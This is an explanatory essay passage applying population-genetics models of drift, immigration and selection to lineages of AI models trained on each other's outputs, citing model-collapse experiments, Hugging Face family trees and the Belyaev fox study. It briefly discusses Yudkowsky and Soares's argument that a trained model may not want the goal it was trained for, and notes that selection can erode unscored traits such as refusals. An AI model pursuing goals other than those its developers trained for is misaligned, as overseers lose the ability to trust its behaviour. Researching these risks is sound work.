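$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

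With n = 200, diversity takes about 138 rounds to halve. Rare items can disappear much sooner. If an item makes up one in 200 of the parent's outputs, 37% of children will receive no examples of it, and their descendants can't recover it from the parent's line.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves a similar result for text. If a model records only how often each word occurs, and its output replaces the whole training corpus each round, the word frequencies follow the Wright–Fisher process exactly. Riis does not claim that large language models follow such a simple rule.

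### Real data as immigration

Immigrants can restore variants that a small population has lost. Gilestro gives real data the same role by adding m real samples to the n inherited ones in every round. When m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about

$$H_{\text{eq}} \approx H^{*}\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

where H* is the diversity of the real data. To see why, trace two draws from a child back through earlier rounds. In each round, they have a chance of about 1/n of coming from the same sample, which makes them identical. They have a chance of about 2m/n that one of them came from real data, in which case they differ as often as two real samples do. The second event is 2m times as likely as the first, whatever the size of n.

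One real sample per round therefore keeps two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 20/21, or about 95%. The diversity kept depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training set. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation.

The formula gives the final level of diversity, which a lineage takes about n/(2m + 1) rounds to approach. With ten real samples per round (m = 10), this is about ten rounds if the sample size n is 200, but about 95,000 if n is two million. Even without real data, a lineage with the larger sample would keep nearly all its diversity for twenty rounds.

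Overall diversity also depends mostly on common items. The probability that m real samples include an item with frequency p is about 1 − e^(−mp). Ten real samples have a 0.1% chance of including an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and a developer would need 10,000 samples per round to raise that chance to 63%.

The choice of real data also affects which rare items survive. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items divided into ten topics. When he used all the real data on one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when he spread the same amount over all ten. By the same reasoning, real mathematics examples would do little to preserve a model's tendency to refuse a rare kind of dangerous request.

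### Predictions and measurements

Le (2026) tested the Wright–Fisher model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* without fitting any parameters to the results. He trained lineages of simple models that predict each word from the two before it, starting with text by Darwin or Melville. He also trained lineages of OPT-125m, a pretrained language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of rare words that remained in the training text, relative to the start.

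| Lineage | New human text per round | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, Darwin, 12 rounds | None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simple model, Darwin, 12 rounds | 10% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Simple model, Darwin, 12 rounds | 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OPT-125m, 10 rounds | None | 0.33 | 0.59 |

For the simple models, the prediction was never wrong by more than 0.03. The second row also shows that overall diversity is a poor measure of whether rare items survive. That row corresponds to about 3,000 real words per round, enough to keep 99.98% of diversity according to the immigration formula, yet half of the rare words disappeared.

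OPT-125m kept far more rare words than predicted. Le attributes this to restarting each generation from the original pretrained weights, which still contained words that had disappeared from the training text.

Gilestro's sequence-generating networks lost diversity more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicted because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image network lost diversity faster than predicted because it concentrated on its most common outputs. It went from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one in fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when he replaced about 10% of its training images with real ones. He could reproduce each departure from the model's predictions by adding one adjustable setting to the model, but this is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

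His paper is a single-author preprint. He credits Anthropic's Claude models with writing the code, running the experiments and writing the first draft under his direction. The main experiments on language models used models with at most 7 billion weights and often only three seeds, so other researchers need to repeat them independently.

### Merging over several generations

In Gilestro's theory, averaging the outputs of several parents does not help a rare item survive. Suppose each of four parents has a 25% chance of holding an item, which makes up a thousandth of the output of any parent that holds it. A child that learns from 100 samples has about a 2.4% chance of getting the item, whether it learns from one random parent or from the average of all four, because the average is more likely to contain the item but contains it in a smaller proportion. Averaging can still reduce drift in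 properties that vary by degree, as in the earlier calculation with four merged parents.

Averaging weights has less predictable effects than averaging outputs. Gilestro trained specialists on three kinds of puzzle and merged them by averaging their weights. On easy tasks with a small model, the merged model reached an accuracy of 0.65, versus 0.59 for the best specialist. On hard tasks with a larger model, the merged model only matched the best specialist at 0.41, while sending each question to the relevant specialist gave 0.50.

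In the six-generation population, three lineages each learned six skills in turn. The table gives their final accuracy across all six skills under different merging rules.

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
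| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages refused merges more often with each generation, regardless of what the partner could add. Theory had suggested that they would refuse when the partner had nothing new to add. Gilestro could not tell whether refusals increased because the lineages had trained for longer or because they had more skills to lose.

Merging did the most damage when the parents had learned conflicting ways to answer the same question, such as "yes/no" and "1/2". The parents' rate of disagreement on test questions predicted the damage moderately well (correlation 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not.

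### Selection against a verifier

Gilestro also added selection to the six-generation population by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. Average accuracy rose faster at first than without selection but ended at almost the same level. A verifier, a program that marks answers right or wrong, tested every skill, so the experiment had no unscored skills.

In a separate simulation, he selected agents partly for agreeing with one another. When he removed the check against correct answers, the population converged on a confident but wrong consensus. He acknowledges that the design of this version guarantees the failure, since it rewards only agreement. The paper's main text describes no experiment in which the verifier tested only some capabilities, so it doesn't show whether selection would preserve the untested ones.

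Le's experiments with filters come closer to that question, although they select text instead of models. In one set of OPT-125m lineages, he kept the half of each generation's output that was most likely under the model. Only 5% of rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% when he kept a random half. The filter selected against text that contained rare words, although it did not measure them directly. For the simple word models, the same filter did no more harm than random selection.

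The effect also depends on what the filter selects for. In Riis's theory, republishing typical text gradually removes patterns longer than the model's short context, but some filters that select for quality or correctness can preserve them.

### Inheritance on Hugging Face

Real model families also change in directions not expected from drift. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The study used the site's records to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep, and compared the descriptions of parent models and their offspring.

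| Trait | Usual direction of change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to more permissive ones |
| Languages | From many languages towards English only |
| Task | From extracting features towards generating text, then classification |
| Documentation | Shorter and more often automatically generated |

The licence changed in 15% of cases and the task in 23%. Laufer and colleagues call these one-way trends "drifts", although drift in population genetics has no direction.

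They also found that siblings were usually more alike than a parent and its child. If changes had no common direction, we would expect the opposite, because two siblings would each have changed separately. Suppose 80% of children replace their parent's documentation with the same automatic template. A parent and child then match 20% of the time, while two siblings match 68% of the time, because either both changed or neither did. Siblings are more alike only if changes are frequent and share a direction. If every licence had a 15% chance of changing, licences alone could not produce this result.

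These trends weaken the case for a pure drift model, which predicts an average change of zero. Repeated lineages would move in the same direction instead of scattering on both sides of their starting point. In the Price equation, this shared movement is transmission change, which a team has to measure because the Wright–Fisher model does not provide its value.

The study compared labels and documentation, not weights or behaviour. A developer chooses a model's licence, and a model labelled only for English may still write good French. We therefore can't infer from these data that fine-tuning changes honesty or refusals in a consistent direction.

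### How models differ from organisms

Gradient training also makes directed change likely in behaviour. Biological mutations arise independently of what an organism needs, whereas gradient training can move an unscored property in the same direction in every lineage. This is the most serious problem for a drift model, although drift may still describe how lineages scatter around their average change.

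Developers can also inspect old checkpoints and restore them, though checkpoints help only if someone notices that a property was lost. In a biological population without recombination, by contrast, a loss that reaches every member is usually permanent. In Gilestro's experiment, merging a model with a stored ancestor did much less damage than merging it with another lineage.

Merging can combine any number of parent models in any proportions, and it involves no sexes. The lack of sexes matters little, because population genetics also covers organisms that exchange genes without them. A more important difference is that averaging weights can damage a skill that both parents have, so a formula for exchanging separate genes may not predict the result.

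Fine-tuned models also pass on what they learned, whereas animals don't usually pass acquired traits to their offspring through their genes. Le tested the effect of this inheritance in a fictional world of 2,000 facts about where people live, with 30% new human text per round. The facts either stayed fixed or had a 40% chance of changing each round.

| Facts | Starting weights each round | Correct answers | Outdated answers |
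|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original model's | 19% | 0% |
| Fixed | Parent's | 65% | 0% |
| Changing | Original model's | 12% | 8% |
| Changing | Parent's | 28% | 21% |

Inheriting weights preserved both useful knowledge and errors. Le's equations predicted what happened to moderately rare and very rare facts well in lineages that restarted from the original model, but they were a poor fit for lineages that inherited weights. Repeated model selection usually involves inheriting weights, so this poor fit is a reason to measure transmission in a model lineage instead of assuming a formula for it.

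### Natural selection or selective breeding?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare gradient training with natural selection. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception. Similarly, training a model to achieve a goal need not make the model want that goal.

One reply is that training is more like selective breeding. A breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and the traits to favour, as a developer chooses training data and rewards. Dogs bred to live with people are generally friendly towards them, so this comparison suggests that developers can produce the behaviour they want under the conditions they train for.

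The comparison with breeding is imperfect because breeders wait for useful variation to arise, while gradient training adjusts the weights directly. Human learning may be a closer match in this respect, although people can't choose what their brains find rewarding. Because gradient training is more precise, it could make it easier to teach a model about human welfare, but a model that understands human welfare won't necessarily act on it.

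The friendliness of dogs is also weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave in unfamiliar situations. The side effects in livestock show that selection can harm traits that breeders leave out of their goal, even though they chose the goal themselves. The comparison with breeding fits best when a developer ranks model variants and keeps one, but it doesn't show how the score correlates with other properties.

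### The farm foxes

A fox-breeding experiment shows how hard it can be to attribute side effects to selection. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Only foxes that acted friendly towards an experimenter, for example by wagging their tails, could breed. About 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation. If tameness followed a bell curve, this was about as selective as keeping the best of 15 model variants.

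The foxes became tamer, and researchers reported many other changes. *Evolution of the sheep coat* lists differently shaped skulls, smaller brains, a longer breeding season, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and white patches of fur. Other domesticated animals have similar traits, which biologists collectively call the domestication syndrome. The experiment seemed to show that selection for tameness alone could produce the syndrome.

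In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute the baseline of Belyaev's fox experiment. They trace its founders to eastern Canada, whereas *Evolution of the sheep coat* describes the founders as wild. According to *Fear and Foxes*, farm foxes from Prince Edward Island had prized fur and could breed in captivity. The population had therefore already adapted to farm life before Belyaev began.

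Elinor Karlsson, one of the researchers, told Science News that the traits of domestication syndrome already existed in the population. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment, disputed her argument but accepted that a small share of fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but considers the team's criteria for the syndrome too strict.

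The dispute is about whether selecting the foxes for tameness caused the changes in their other traits, not whether it made them tamer. That causal link is hard to establish without knowing how common those traits were among the founders.

### Founders and control lines

Someone who looks only at the final models can easily mistake a trait inherited by chance for one that selection produced. Suppose 8% of a team's first variants have an unusual trait that is unrelated to the score. The highest-scoring variant has an 8% chance of having it and may pass it to the whole lineage. With ten independent traits of this kind, there is a 57% chance that the highest-scoring variant has at least one.

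Measuring the founders and all the first variants would show which traits were already present. The team would also need several unselected control lines, as in the safety experiment described earlier. These lines should start from the same founders as the selected lines and have the same training data and the same numbers of parents and merges. The fox breeders periodically brought in animals from other farms to limit inbreeding and drift. If a team brings in outside models, it should add the same ones to both the selected and control lines, because these models can carry traits of their own.

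Developers have an advantage over the fox breeders because they can keep exact copies of the founding models. If someone later thinks of a property nobody measured at the start, developers can test those copies for it.
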